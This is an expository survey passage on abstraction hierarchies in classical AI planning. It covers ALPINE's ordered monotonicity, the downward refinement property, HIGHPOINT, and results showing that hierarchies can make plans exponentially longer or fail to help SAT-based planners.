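ABSTRIPS relies on a person to supply a rough order of importance, and a planner using its levels can undo at a lower level what it achieved at a higher one. *Learning Abstraction Hierarchies for Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1990) introduced ALPINE, which addresses both problems. It derives the levels from the problem description and accepts only hierarchies it can show to be ordered monotonic.

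### A claim about every refinement

Suppose a planner has solved a problem at level i and then refines the plan at level i − 1. Knoblock calls the result an ordered refinement if the steps the planner inserts change only literals ranked below i. A hierarchy is ordered monotonic if, for every problem and every abstract plan that solves it without useless steps, every refinement is an ordered refinement.

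Ordered monotonicity is a property of the problem and its abstraction levels, regardless of what the planner does, because the definition covers every refinement of an abstract plan. AbTweak has to reject refinements that undo parts of an abstract plan, but an ordered monotonic hierarchy has no such refinements.

Since a plan can have infinitely many refinements, ALPINE cannot check them individually. It looks at the operators instead.

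### From operators to levels

The basic version of Knoblock's algorithm relies on two rules:

1. All the effects of an operator have the same level.
2. No precondition of an operator ranks higher than its effects.

These rules are enough because no step the planner inserts to make a low-ranked literal true, or to satisfy the preconditions of such a step, can change a high-ranked literal. By the first rule, the step that makes the literal true changes only literals at the same low level. By the second, its preconditions rank no higher. If the planner inserts another step to satisfy one of those preconditions, that step's effects rank no higher either, and the same reasoning applies to each further step.

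ALPINE turns the rules into a graph. Each literal shares a node with its negation, because an operator can't change one without changing the other. An arrow from one node to another means the first can't rank below the second. For each operator, the algorithm draws arrows in both directions between the effects, and from the effects to the preconditions. Literals on a cycle must have the same level, so the algorithm merges their nodes into one. It then sorts the resulting nodes into an order that respects the arrows.

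The two-room robot from the first section has three changeable literals: "in room 1", "in room 2" and "door open". The operator "go" makes one room literal true and the other false, so arrows run both ways between them. "Go" also requires an open door, which adds arrows from the room literals to the door literal. "Open" and "close" involve only the door, so they add no arrows. The two room literals merge, and no arrow leads back to them from the door, so the sort puts room position above door status. Bacchus and Yang chose these same levels by hand. The top-level plan for reaching room 2 is "go", and refinement can add only steps that open or close the door.

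The basic algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the operator descriptions. It is fast because it never explores the states that the operators can produce, but it treats some impossible interactions as possible. The arrows may also allow several orders. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, show that an unlucky choice among them can make the plans exponentially longer.

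### How one precondition removes a level

In the original example, the robot can open and close the door from anywhere. Suppose instead that "open" and "close" each have a room 1 version and a room 2 version, and the robot must be in the matching room to use them. The second rule then adds arrows from the door literal to both room literals. Arrows already run the other way, so all three literals form a cycle and the two levels collapse into one.

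The collapse is justified even though the robot is always beside the door. Suppose room position still ranked above door status, and the robot starts in room 2 with the door open and only has to close it. The top-level problem would have no goal left, so the empty plan would solve it. One refinement closes the door from room 2. Another moves the robot to room 1 and closes the door from there. Neither step in the second plan is redundant, because the robot has to be in room 1 to use that version of "close". Yet "go" changes the robot's room, which the abstract plan left unchanged, so the robot could change rooms after a person had approved a plan in which it stays put.

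Bacchus and Yang object that ordered monotonicity is often so strong that only trivial hierarchies satisfy it. A hierarchy with one level always has the property because it has no abstract plans to refine. With such a hierarchy, the only plan a person can approve is the concrete one.

ALPINE sometimes misses levels that exist. To stack block A on B and B on C, with C on the table, a planner could place C first, then B, then A, without having to disturb a lower block again. Knoblock concedes that ALPINE cannot find this hierarchy because, judging by the operators alone, any block might interfere with any other. The result also depends on how the operators are written. If the Tower of Hanoi has separate operators for each disk, ALPINE ranks the disks by size. If it has one operator for moving any disk, the basic algorithm finds no levels, and Knoblock had to build an extended version that works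 out which disks can interfere with which.

### Keeping the levels apart

ALPINE avoids some collapses by building a new hierarchy for each problem. It considers only the operators that could help achieve the goal, and it lets their side effects rank below the effects that matter to the goal.

ALPINE also drops an arrow when it can show that a precondition will already hold. For example, to push a box through a door, the robot must be in the room beside the door, and the door must be open. Opening the door also requires the robot to be in that room. If the robot's room has the higher rank, the planner will already have brought the robot there before it considers the door. Opening the door then never requires a change of room, so door status can go on a lower level. This reasoning fails when the goal mentions a door, because no higher-level step has brought the robot to it. For the earlier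 seven-room problem, which asks for two closed doors, ALPINE put the robot's room and door status on the same level, below the boxes' rooms.

ALPINE can also ignore some possibilities because of how PRODIGY plans. The user marks some effects of each operator as primary, and PRODIGY applies the operator only to achieve those. For example, pushing a box into another room also moves the robot, but PRODIGY never pushes a box just to move the robot, so ALPINE can ignore that possibility. The resulting guarantee holds for PRODIGY's refinements, but a planner that did push boxes just to move the robot could break it.

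Fink and Yang, in *Forbidding Preconditions and Ordered Abstraction Hierarchies*, show that ALPINE's second rule is stronger than it needs to be. In their example, a robot needs two keys to unlock a safe. Once the safe is unlocked, the robot can open it, and once it is open, the robot can put both keys inside. But whenever the robot picks up one key, it loses the other. The second rule produces a cycle:

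- "Keys in safe" must rank at least as high as "open", because the robot can put the keys in only if the safe is open.
- "Open" must rank at least as high as "unlocked".
- "Unlocked" must rank at least as high as "holding key 1".
- "Holding key 1" must rank at least as high as "keys in safe", because the robot can pick up a key only if the keys are not in the safe.

ALPINE therefore puts everything on one level. But the third constraint is unnecessary, because it matters only if the planner might fetch a missing key to unlock the safe, and a robot that has lost a key can never hold both keys again.

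Fink and Yang call "holding key 1" a forbidding precondition of unlocking because once it is false, no correct plan can apply the operator. They keep ALPINE's first rule and apply the second only to preconditions that are not forbidding. The safe problem then has four levels, with holding the keys at the top, followed by "keys in safe", "open" and "unlocked". They state that a hierarchy is ordered monotonic if and only if it satisfies these revised rules, so relaxing the rules further would admit hierarchies that lack the property.

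The two-room robot's levels still fail under the revised rules. A robot in the wrong room can walk to the right one, so being in a particular room is not a forbidding precondition of closing the door from that room.

Fink and Yang refer to Fink's thesis for the proof. *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies* proves the result for a slightly weaker property, which Fink calls semi-ordered. Under this property, a refinement may insert steps that change high-ranked literals, provided that the plan still works with all of those steps removed. An approver gets the full protection only if the planner removes them. The proof that the rules are necessary also assumes that the domain has no axioms restricting a problem's initial states.

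Forbidding preconditions are also hard to find. Fink and Yang give a quick test that looks for a group of preconditions in which every operator that achieves one destroys another, as with the two keys, but it misses some cases. When it is uncertain whether a precondition is forbidding, they propose leaving the constraint out and adding it if planning runs into trouble. Until the program has added all the necessary constraints, the hierarchy may not be ordered monotonic.

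### Experiments in PRODIGY

Knoblock tested ALPINE's hierarchies on random problems in three worlds. The first was the original STRIPS world of rooms, boxes and doors. The second added locks and keys, and let the robot carry objects as well as push them. The third was a machine shop, where the planner had to choose operations such as drilling and painting, then schedule them on machines. PRODIGY had up to 600 seconds of processor time for each problem. The table compares its performance with and without ALPINE's levels.

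| World | Problems | Search time with ALPINE | Plan length with ALPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with locks and keys | 250 | no significant difference overall; significantly shorter when solutions had 40 or more steps | significantly shorter |
| Machine shop | 250 | no significant difference over all solvable problems; significantly shorter when solutions had ten or more steps, and on unsolvable problems | significantly shorter |
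| Original STRIPS robot | 200 | no significant difference | significantly shorter |

On some problems, the savings were much larger than average. In one problem with locks and keys, the robot had to put box A next to box D in room 4 and take box B to room 3. Boxes that are next to each other must be in the same room, so ALPINE added "box D in room 4" to the goal. It put the boxes' rooms at the top level of the hierarchy. The middle level contained the robot's room, the keys, the locks and which boxes were next to each other, and the bottom level contained opening and closing doors. With this hierarchy, PRODIGY's search time fell from 194.6 seconds to 19.2, it searched 194 nodes instead of 4,069, and the plan shrank from 76 steps to 45. In a machine-shop problem, the time fell from 164.7 seconds to 7.0, and the plan stayed the same length.

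On small problems, building and using the hierarchy could take more time than it saved. ALPINE took 0.3 to 4.5 seconds to build a hierarchy for each problem, after a longer analysis that it ran once for each world. In the original STRIPS world, PRODIGY was already fast without a hierarchy because it could repair most mistakes by adding more steps. These repairs made its plans longer, and on the hardest problems the plans averaged 50 percent more steps than those it found with ALPINE.

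Knoblock also compared ALPINE with hand-written control rules for guiding PRODIGY's search. On the larger problems with locks and keys, the difference in search time was not significant. On the larger machine-shop problems, ALPINE was significantly faster, and combining its levels with the rules worked better still.

Ordered monotonicity may not account for all of these savings. According to Bacchus and Yang, the hierarchies for the lock-and-key world and the machine shop also had the downward refinement property, which contributed significantly to their efficiency. This is hard to reconcile with Knoblock's observation that an abstract plan in the lock-and-key world may have no refinement because the robot cannot unlock one of the doors. The experiments measured search time and plan length, which don't show how much of an abstract plan a person could rely on, so the approver has to depend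 on the proof for that.

### What approval would settle

Suppose an ordered monotonic hierarchy ranks the robot's room at the top, and a person approves a top-level plan that moves the robot from room 1 to room 2 and then to room 4. In every refinement, the robot makes exactly these two moves between rooms. It can't detour through room 3, because that would take an inserted step that changes its room, which ordered monotonicity forbids. The same holds at each lower level, so the concrete plan passes through the approved high-level states in the approved order. The approver doesn't need to know how the planner chooses among refinements, as long as the planner refines this plan and doesn't replace it.

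But the plan may have no refinement, for instance if the door between rooms 2 and 4 is locked and the key is missing. The planner may then switch to an unapproved plan that does go through room 3. Bacchus and Yang's HIGHPOINT system extends ALPINE to make such failures less common.

The approved plan also does not constrain any lower-ranked literals, which may include the burglar alarm. ALPINE would not rank the alarm above the door, as the hierarchy in the first section did. The operator "force" changes both, so the first rule puts them on the same level, below the robot's room. "Force, go, close" is then an ordered refinement of "go", because the inserted steps change only low-ranked literals. The hierarchy is ordered monotonic, but the robot can still switch off the alarm, and the top-level plan no longer includes the alarm's state.

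An owner who wants the alarm back at the top level must move the door there too. That leaves a single level, so the owner has to read the whole concrete plan. The owner can instead add "alarm on" to the goal. No operator can switch the alarm back on, so a plan that uses "force" can no longer solve the problem.

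## When abstract plans can always be refined: the downward refinement property

Ordered monotonicity protects the high-ranked facts in an abstract plan, but the plan may still have no refinement. The downward refinement property (DRP) rules this out for problems that have a solution. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) found that good hierarchies either had the property or came close, and they worked out conditions that guarantee it.

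A hierarchy has the DRP if, for every problem with a concrete solution, every well-justified abstract plan has a monotonic refinement at the next level down. A plan is well-justified if removing any single operator would make it incorrect. A monotonic refinement is a well-justified lower-level plan that shrinks back to the abstract plan under the test applied earlier to "open, go, close". Bacchus and Yang adapted the idea from Knoblock and colleagues, replacing their backward procedure with well-justification, which removes slightly more redundant steps.

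Bacchus and Yang's formal definition omits the condition that the problem has a concrete solution, although their analysis relies on it. Without this condition, a single door welded shut would violate the downward refinement property, because the abstract plan "go to room 2" would have no refinement, even though no other abstract plan would have worked either. With the condition, a failed refinement violates the property only if the planner could have avoided the failure by choosing a different abstract plan.

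### A locked door and an open one

Suppose two doors connect rooms 1 and 2. Door 1 is locked, and its key is on a shelf too high for the robot. Door 2 is open. The robot starts in room 1 and must reach room 2, and the hierarchy ranks the robot's location above everything to do with doors and keys. At the abstract level, "go through door 1" and "go through door 2" are both correct, well-justified plans. The second needs no further steps, but the first has no refinement because the robot can't reach the key, so the hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property.

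If replanning from scratch counted as refinement, every hierarchy would have the DRP, because a solvable problem always has some concrete plan to switch to. Monotonic refinement rules this out. A concrete plan that goes through door 2 still goes through door 2 when the doors' status is ignored, so its abstract version is different from the plan the planner set out to refine.

The definition also excludes a less obvious case, in which the key hangs in room 2. The robot can go through door 2, take the key, come back, unlock and open door 1, and go through it. This concrete plan includes the approved step and reaches the goal. Ignoring the key and the lock leaves three steps: go through door 2, go back through door 2, and go through door 1. No single step can be removed, because without the first the robot isn't in room 2 and can't come back, without the second it isn't in room 1 and can't use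 door 1, and without the third it ends in the wrong room. The plan doesn't reduce to "go through door 1", so it is not a monotonic refinement, and the DRP still fails. This result is reasonable because an owner who agreed to one trip between the rooms wouldn't expect three.

Putting the missing fact at the top of the hierarchy would not necessarily help. In one of Bacchus and Yang's test worlds, some doors can never be opened. Whether a door is openable is a permanent fact, so it has the highest criticality and is included at the abstract level. But it is a precondition only of the operator that opens the door, and the abstract plan does not contain that operator. The planner can therefore send the robot through a door that cannot be opened.

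### Filling every gap

To find out when refinement always works, Bacchus and Yang look at the gaps between adjacent operators in a plan. They add a dummy operator at the start, which makes the initial facts true, and another at the end, whose preconditions are the goal. Refining a plan then consists only of filling these gaps.

Between two adjacent operators, the abstract plan passes through an abstract state, such as "robot in room 2". Many detailed states agree with it, because the doors may be open or closed and the keys may be anywhere. Bacchus and Yang prove that a hierarchy has the DRP if lower-level steps can lead from every detailed state that the first operator might produce to one where the next operator's restored preconditions are true. Every state along the way must still agree with the abstract state.

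The proof constructs a refinement of any abstract plan by filling each gap with such a sequence. Every original operator still has its high-ranked preconditions, because the inserted steps changed nothing at that level, and it has its low-ranked preconditions because the inserted steps achieved them. The longer plan is therefore correct. If the low-ranked literals are ignored again, the inserted steps become redundant, and deleting them one at a time leaves the abstract plan. No further steps can be deleted because the abstract plan was already well-justified.

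This condition is stricter than the downward refinement property. It forbids inserted steps from changing any high-ranked literal, even temporarily, whereas a monotonic refinement may change high-ranked literals that the abstract plan doesn't depend on. A hierarchy can therefore fail the condition and still have the property.

### Testing pairs of operators

Since a planner can't try every plan and every state, Bacchus and Yang turn the condition into a test they call k-ary connectivity, which applies to ordered pairs of operators at a given level.

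1. Apply the first operator to its own preconditions. The result contains only what is certain to be true after that operator. If this contradicts the second operator's preconditions at the abstract level, the two can never be adjacent in an abstract plan, and the pair passes.
2. If the second operator has no preconditions to satisfy at the lower level, there is no gap to fill, and the pair passes.
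3. Otherwise, search for a sequence of k lower-level operators that leads from the result of the first operator to the second operator's preconditions without changing any higher-ranked literal. The pair passes if there is one.

If every pair that could matter passes at every level, the hierarchy has the DRP. In the house with two doors, one such pair is "enter room 1 through door 2" followed by "leave room 1 through door 1". This pair fails whether the key is on the high shelf or in room 2, because the robot cannot open door 1 while it stays in room 1.

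Searching for sequences takes time exponential in k, so k has to be small. The test can therefore reject a pair even when the planner could always fill the gap. For example, if opening a door always took three steps, the pair would fail with k = 2. The number of pairs can also be large, because each combination of specific doors, rooms and boxes gives a separate operator.

The connectivity test also detects the conflict over the workshop's single socket, which ABSTRIPS misses because it checks each precondition separately. The test requires one sequence that leaves both the lamp and the power saw plugged in, and no such sequence exists.

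The DRP is a strict standard, and *Calculating Criticalities*, by Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues, notes that relatively few hierarchies have it. The paper adds that a planner that backtracks through many abstract plans can take exponentially longer than one that solves the original problem directly. How much a missing DRP slows planning depends on how often refinement fails and how long the planner takes to detect the failure.

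### The cost when every plan is refinable

Bacchus and Yang model the search as a tree of plans. The root is a trivial one-step plan that stands for the whole problem, and the concrete plans are n levels below it. Each plan is refinable with probability p, and a refinable plan has B refinements. As before, filling one gap takes k steps with b choices at each, so the search considers about b^k possibilities.

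If p = 1, the model reduces to the calculation in the first section, where the amount of search grows in proportion to b^k × k^(n−1). This is Knoblock's reduction from exponential to linear search. The DRP guarantees one assumption behind that result, that the planner never backtracks across levels, but it doesn't guarantee that the gaps are independent and about equally long. The result also assumes that longer plans come with more levels, so that k doesn't grow, and that the planner finds a shortest plan, or one longer by at most a constant factor, as Bäckström and Jonsson note in their account of Knoblock's analysis.

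In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk can have its own level, so longer plans can have more levels. In many other domains the number of levels is fixed, so k has to grow with the length of the plan. With two levels, a plan of 100 steps leaves gaps of about ten steps, and a plan of 10,000 steps leaves gaps of about 100. Search time is still exponential, but in the square root of the plan's length, which is a large improvement over searching without a hierarchy. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* reports experiments in a domain that meets all of Knoblock's assumptions and in others that do not strictly meet them.

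### The cost when some plans are dead ends

When p is below 1, the planner may refine a plan through several levels before it discovers that none of the resulting plans can be completed. Let D(i) be the expected cost of exploring such a dead end from a plan at level i, where level 0 is concrete. The planner first tries to refine that plan, which has k^(n−i) gaps. With probability p it succeeds, and then it has B further dead ends to explore. This gives

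D(i) = k^(n−i) × b^k + pB × D(i−1), with D(0) = 0.

Each extra level multiplies the deepest part of the search effort by pB, the average number of refinable plans that one refinable plan produces. If pB is below 1, a typical line of refinements dies out, just as a family name does when each bearer passes it on to fewer than one child on average.

The planner also has to get past the dead ends to reach a plan that works. If m of a plan's B refinements lead to a solution and the planner tries them in random order, it explores (B − m)/(m + 1) dead ends on average first. With one good refinement out of ten, that is 4.5. Combining the two calculations, Bacchus and Yang get these growth rates for problems that have a solution:

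| Probability p that a plan is refinable | Cost grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| 1 | b^k × k^(n−1) |
| below 1/B | b^k × k^(n−1) |
| exactly 1/B | b^k × k^(n−1) × n |
| between 1/B and 1 | b^k × k^(n−1) × (pB)^(n−1) |

For example, if B = 10, p = 0.5 and n = 4, then pB = 5 and the extra factor is 5³ = 125. A fifth level would raise it to 625. These figures are growth rates, so the planner doesn't actually take 125 times as long. If k = 3, a search without dead ends takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units of b^k. A dead end takes 27 units if it starts at level 1, 144 at level 2 and 723 at level 3, by the formula for D(i). The planner explores about one dead end starting at each of these levels, so the total is about 925 units, or 23 times the work without dead ends.

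*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) describes the middle range as a phase boundary, where abstraction does not necessarily make search more efficient. When p is very low, the planner reaches many dead ends but abandons each one quickly, because hardly any can be refined even once. When p is close to 1, dead ends take a long time to explore, but there are few of them. In between, the planner reaches a substantial number of dead ends and can refine many of them through several levels before they fail. The low range is of little practical help because abstract plans usually have many refinements. With B = 100, p would have to be below 0.01 to fall in this range.

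The formula for D(i) overstates the cost if refinements succeed or fail independently, as the model assumes. It gives a plan that can't be refined into a concrete solution the same chance of having refinements at the next level as any other plan. But when p = 0.5, a refinable plan has ten refinements, and the chance that all ten are unrefinable is only about one in 1,000. So a plan that can't lead to a concrete solution almost certainly has no refinements at all, and the planner detects this immediately. Correcting for this reduces the cost in the example from 23 times the minimum to about twice the minimum. The worst case moves to just below p = 1/B, where the cost is about seven times the minimum.

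The larger figure is more realistic when failures share a cause. Suppose the abstract plan takes a box through a door that will not open, and the planner works out how to move the box before it considers doors. It can attach the box to the robot in several ways, each of which refines the plan by one more level. All of them fail at the door, but the planner may try every one before it reconsiders the route.

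The order of the levels therefore affects the amount of search. Bacchus and Yang let p, the probability of refinement, vary between levels and find that the planner usually searches less when p rises towards the concrete level. Plans that are going to fail then tend to fail early, before the planner has done much work on them.

If a problem has no solution, no abstract plan can be refined into a working concrete plan. According to the model, a planner can establish this very quickly when refinement rarely succeeds. If p is below 1/(Bk), the amount of search doesn't grow with the length of the plans. When p is high, the planner may have to explore nearly the whole tree before it can conclude that the problem has no solution.

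For long enough plans, a hierarchy with short, independent gaps beats direct search even if the planner has to explore every abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang conclude that breaking a problem into small, independent parts is the most important thing a hierarchy does. But the planners of the time could not solve problems long enough for this advantage to outweigh the work wasted on dead ends.

### HIGHPOINT: measuring how often refinement works

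Bacchus and Yang used these results to build HIGHPOINT, which improves on ALPINE's hierarchies. ALPINE's graph often allows several orders for the levels, and ALPINE chooses among them without regard to how often refinement will succeed. HIGHPOINT estimates this frequency for each possible placement of one group of literals above another. It picks random pairs of operators that could be adjacent in an abstract plan and gives the planner AbTweak a limited time to fill the gap between them. The proportion of gaps AbTweak fills is the estimate of p.

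In a world where a robot moves boxes through doors, for example, the estimate for ranking the boxes' rooms above door status is close to the proportion of doors that can be opened. If an estimate falls below a threshold set by the user, and the reverse order is impossible or just as unreliable, HIGHPOINT merges the two levels. It then orders the remaining levels so that the probability of refinement rises towards the concrete level. The resulting hierarchy, which Bacchus and Yang call near-DRP, keeps ALPINE's ordered monotonicity, but some abstract plans may still have no refinement.

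They compared ALPINE and HIGHPOINT by running AbTweak with each system's hierarchies in three worlds. When every abstract plan could be refined, HIGHPOINT kept ALPINE's hierarchy, so it only added set-up time. The table shows the results when many abstract plans could not be refined. The speeds are for sets of problems with solutions of the same length.

| World | Why abstract plans fail | HIGHPOINT's change | Speed compared with ALPINE's hierarchy |
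|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moving boxes | some doors cannot be opened | considers doors before attaching or loading boxes | almost twice as fast |
| Printing files | most devices are out of reach of a power outlet | merges "plugged in" with "power on" | more than three times as fast |
| Flying cargo | cargo can change terminals at only a few airports | merges the cargo's airport with its terminal | about four times as fast |

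HIGHPOINT's advantage grew as solutions became longer. In the cargo world, merging the two levels left no abstraction apart from permanent facts, so the largest improvement came from giving up the hierarchy. This helps the planner, but a reviewer then has no plan shorter than the concrete one to approve.

Bundy and colleagues later ran both systems on the same kinds of problem and found a smaller difference in the box-moving world. Their version had six rooms and seven doors, two of them locked, which left only one route between any two rooms. They gave AbTweak 120 problems across four such layouts and stopped it if it searched more than 2,000 nodes. It exceeded this limit on nine problems with ALPINE's hierarchy and eight with HIGHPOINT's. The table gives the averages for the problems it solved.

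| Steps in plan | Seconds with ALPINE | Seconds with HIGHPOINT | Nodes with ALPINE | Nodes with HIGHPOINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 28.30 | 28.30 |
| 6 | 6.20 | 5.33 | 162.92 | 160.32 |
| 8 | 39.42 | 29.03 | 775.08 | 752.67 |
| 10 | 82.58 | 69.64 | 1,729.78 | 1,654.87 |

HIGHPOINT's hierarchy reduced the time by 14 to 26 percent but the number of nodes by less than 5 percent. The last row makes ALPINE look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out the extra problem that AbTweak failed to solve. According to Bundy and colleagues, ALPINE's poor averages came entirely from a few problems on which AbTweak backtracked extensively. The layout may explain why the gain was smaller than in the original experiment. Bacchus and Yang put two doors between each pair of adjacent rooms, which gave the planner many more routes that looked correct but failed at a door.

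HIGHPOINT's tests also take time. When every door could be opened, it took 22.32 seconds to build the same hierarchy that ALPINE built in 0.01 seconds. Running the tests is worthwhile only if the user has many problems to solve in the same world, or a few long ones.

The difference was clearer in the printing world, where Bundy and colleagues placed only one computer and one printer within reach of an outlet. ALPINE's hierarchy leaves "plugged in" until last, so AbTweak often planned to use devices that had no power and then had to backtrack. HIGHPOINT's hierarchy required much less backtracking.

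In their manufacturing world, an abstract plan is even less likely to be refinable. The planner must shape, drill and paint one object from a large stock, but it can paint only steel, and only one object is steel. ALPINE puts painting on the lowest level, so the planner can choose any object and plan the shaping and drilling before reaching the level where it turns out that the object can't be painted. HIGHPOINT puts all three operations on the same level.

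### What the DRP gives a reviewer

Suppose a person approves the abstract plan "go through door 1" and the hierarchy has the DRP. If the planner searches exhaustively and finds no refinement of that plan, the problem has no concrete solution, so no other abstract plan would have worked either. The planner can then report that the job is impossible, and it never needs to replace the approved plan with one the person has not seen.

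Without the DRP, a planner can search efficiently and still abandon most of the plans a reviewer approves. In Bacchus and Yang's model, search is fast when p is below 1/B because the planner can abandon failed plans quickly. But with B = 10 and p = 0.05, fewer than one abstract plan in 100 survives three levels of refinement, so a reviewer who approved the first plan found would almost always see it abandoned. Even at p = 0.5, about half of the approved plans would fail. HIGHPOINT's threshold reduces this risk, but only the full DRP removes it.

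As with the burglar alarm, the reviewer still can't tell which refinement the planner will choose. If the owner leaves both the key to door 1 and a power drill in room 1, the robot can certainly get through the door, but whether it unlocks the door or drills out the lock depends on which refinement the planner finds first.

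## How a well-behaved hierarchy can still produce exponentially longer plans

The downward refinement property and ordered monotonicity do not limit plan length. In 1995 Bäckström and Jonsson constructed a family of problems in which a planner using a hierarchy with both properties produces exponentially longer plans than necessary and takes exponentially longer to find them.

### A row of switches

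The facts in the example are like a row of switches, numbered from 0 and grouped in pairs, so 0 and 1 form a pair, as do 2 and 3, and so on. All the switches are initially off, and the goal is to have the last two on. Each switch has one operator that turns it on and another that turns it off, and both have the same preconditions.

| Switch | When the planner can turn it on or off |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | at any time |
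| even-numbered, from 2 up | when both switches in the pair below are on |
| odd-numbered, from 3 up | when both switches in the pair below are off |

With four switches, the best plan takes four steps. It turns on switch 3 first, while 0 and 1 are still off, and then turns on 1, 0 and 2. A planner that starts with switch 2 has to turn 0 and 1 on for it and then off again for switch 3, which takes six steps.

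Bäckström and Jonsson compare two hierarchies that give each switch its own level and rank later pairs above earlier ones. They differ only within each pair, where the good hierarchy ranks the odd switch higher and the poor one ranks the even switch higher.

The planner first solves the top level. Each abstract state along that solution becomes a subgoal at the next level down, and the planner finds a shortest plan from each subgoal to the next. For four switches this gives the following plans.

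| Level | Good ordering adds | Plan | Poor ordering adds | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | switch 3 | 3 on | switch 2 | 2 on |
| Second | switch 2 | 3 on, 2 on | switch 3 | 2 on, 3 on |
| Third | switch 1 | 3 on, 1 on, 2 on | switch 0 | 0 on, 2 on, 0 off, 3 on |
| Bottom | switch 0 | 3 on, 1 on, 0 on, 2 on | switch 1 | 0 on, 1 on, 2 on, 0 off, 1 off, 3 on |

The two orders look equally good at the second level, where both take two steps because the planner still ignores switches 0 and 1. Under the poor ordering, it has already planned to turn on switch 2, so it adds the step for switch 3 at the end, and every lower level has to fit its own steps around that order.

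The damage doubles with each additional pair. Let L(n) be the length of the plan for n switches, with L(2) = 2. Under the good ordering, the planner turns on the odd switch of the last pair, gets the pair below on, and then turns on the even switch, so L(n) = L(n − 2) + 2. Under the poor ordering it has to get the pair below on and then off again. Each of these jobs takes L(n − 2) steps, so L(n) = 2L(n − 2) + 2. The solutions are

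L(n) = n for the good ordering, and L(n) = 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 for the poor one.

With 20 switches, that is 20 steps against 2,046, which violates the assumption about plan length behind Knoblock's linear search.

### Nobody can reliably pick the good ordering

ALPINE's rules require each pair to rank at least as high as the pair below it, but they don't determine the order within a pair, so ALPINE may return either hierarchy. HIGHPOINT can't distinguish the two hierarchies either, because every abstract plan can be refined under both.

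Knoblock replied that the full version of ALPINE merges neighbouring levels that contain no part of the goal. In this example it would put every switch except the last pair on one level, which Knoblock considered the right behaviour. With 20 switches, merging cuts the plan from 2,046 steps to 38 even if the last pair is in the poor order. But the planner must then handle 18 switches on a single level without help from the hierarchy. Bäckström and Jonsson answered that their result still holds if the goal is to have every switch on. Each level then contains part of the goal, so ALPINE doesn't merge any of them. With four switches, the good ordering still takes four steps, while the poor one now takes eight.

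A better way of ordering the levels would not solve the problem in general. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that choosing the ordering that permits the shortest plan is NP-hard. Their proof uses a goal that the planner can reach in two ways. One takes a fixed number of steps, and the other takes as many steps as it needs to cover a set of items with the fewest possible groups, a standard NP-complete problem. The planner ignores lower-level preconditions while planning at the upper level, so it commits to whichever way has its preconditions on the lower level, as if meeting them took no steps. To choose the right order, the algorithm would have to determine which way is shorter. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an ordering whose plans stay within a constant factor of the shortest.

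Bäckström and Jonsson show that SNLP, a planner without a hierarchy, solves the switch problem in polynomial time if it tries to reuse what is already in the plan before adding new steps. Switches 0 and 1 are already off at the start, so SNLP can use that for switch 3 and put switch 3 first. AbTweak also seems to cope with this example, but they expect the hardness results to apply to it too.

They do not conclude that planners should abandon abstraction. Their example is artificial, though they argue it is no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi, where even the shortest plans are exponentially long.

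### Solving the simplified problem instead

In *Friends or Foes?*, Hoffmann, Sabharwal and Domshlak (2006) tested a different use of abstraction. They gave planners a simplified version of a problem and checked whether the resulting plan also solved the original. If it didn't, the length of a shortest abstract plan was still a lower bound on the length of any real plan.

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' test worlds involves delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. A package going from one city to another never needs to stop in a third, so they merged all its possible positions in other cities into one. With ten cities, two locations in each and six packages, this makes the state space more than 16 million times smaller without shortening the best plan. They expected SATPLAN'04, a leading planner of the time, to become much faster, but it didn't.

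A blind search, which has no guidance about where the goal lies, benefits from a smaller space, but a planner with good guidance already avoids most of the space that the abstraction removes. A planner with perfect distance estimates goes straight to the goal, and no abstraction can improve on that.

SATPLAN'04 encodes whether a plan of a given length exists as a logical formula, and it often spends most of its time proving that no such plan exists. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that, for nearly all the encodings and abstractions they considered, simplifying the problem never makes the shortest such proof shorter. It can make the proof exponentially longer. Suppose a problem has two unrelated parts, one large and one tiny, and neither can be solved within the given length. A planner can reject the whole problem by showing that the tiny part is unsolvable. If the abstraction makes the tiny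 part solvable, the planner must instead prove that the large part is unsolvable.

SATPLAN'04 gained a consistent advantage from abstraction in only one of 17 planning-competition domains, which involved scheduling satellites. In nine others, it was faster on the original problems, with few exceptions. The test conditions favored abstraction, since Hoffmann and colleagues used the best-performing abstraction for each problem and did not count the time needed to build it. A planner that searched blindly did benefit consistently in the domains where it produced usable results.

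Abstraction also helped the guided planners when much of the problem was irrelevant. In the package world, SATPLAN'04 ran faster on the simplified problems when fewer than about 42 percent of the facts were relevant. The competition problems averaged 42 percent, which may explain why abstraction looked so unpromising on them. Hoffmann and colleagues note that abstraction works very well in software and circuit verification, which often involves far more irrelevant detail.

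### Distances that need no refinable plan

In the 13 hardest package problems, only four of the abstract plans worked in the original problem, but all 13 were exactly as long as the shortest real plan. An abstract plan that fails can therefore still give the correct length of the shortest real plan.

The other main use of abstraction is to estimate the cost of reaching the goal during search. The search algorithm A* repeatedly explores the state with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, it is called admissible, and A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan. Merging states gives an admissible estimate because every real path has an abstract counterpart that costs no more. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, ignoring the small disk gives an estimate of three moves when the true distance is seven. If the small disk is stuck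 and the three-move plan has no refinement, the estimate is still admissible because an unreachable goal counts as infinitely far away.

If the planner computes these estimates by blind search, the abstraction must merge states to reduce the total work. This follows from a theorem that Valtorta proved, Holte and others later generalised, and Bäckström and Jonsson restate: if a blind search of the real problem would have to explore a state, A* must explore either that state or its abstract counterpart. An abstraction that keeps all 27 Hanoi states and only relaxes the rules therefore can't reduce the total work. Merging them into nine can, because exploring one abstract state may save the planner from exploring several real ones.

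Planners often compute the abstract distances in advance and look them up during the search. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a program for each of seven domains that chooses which facts the abstractions keep. The planner combines several abstractions by dividing each action's cost among them, so that their estimates can be added without exceeding the true cost. The estimates remain admissible even if a badly written program chooses uninformative facts.

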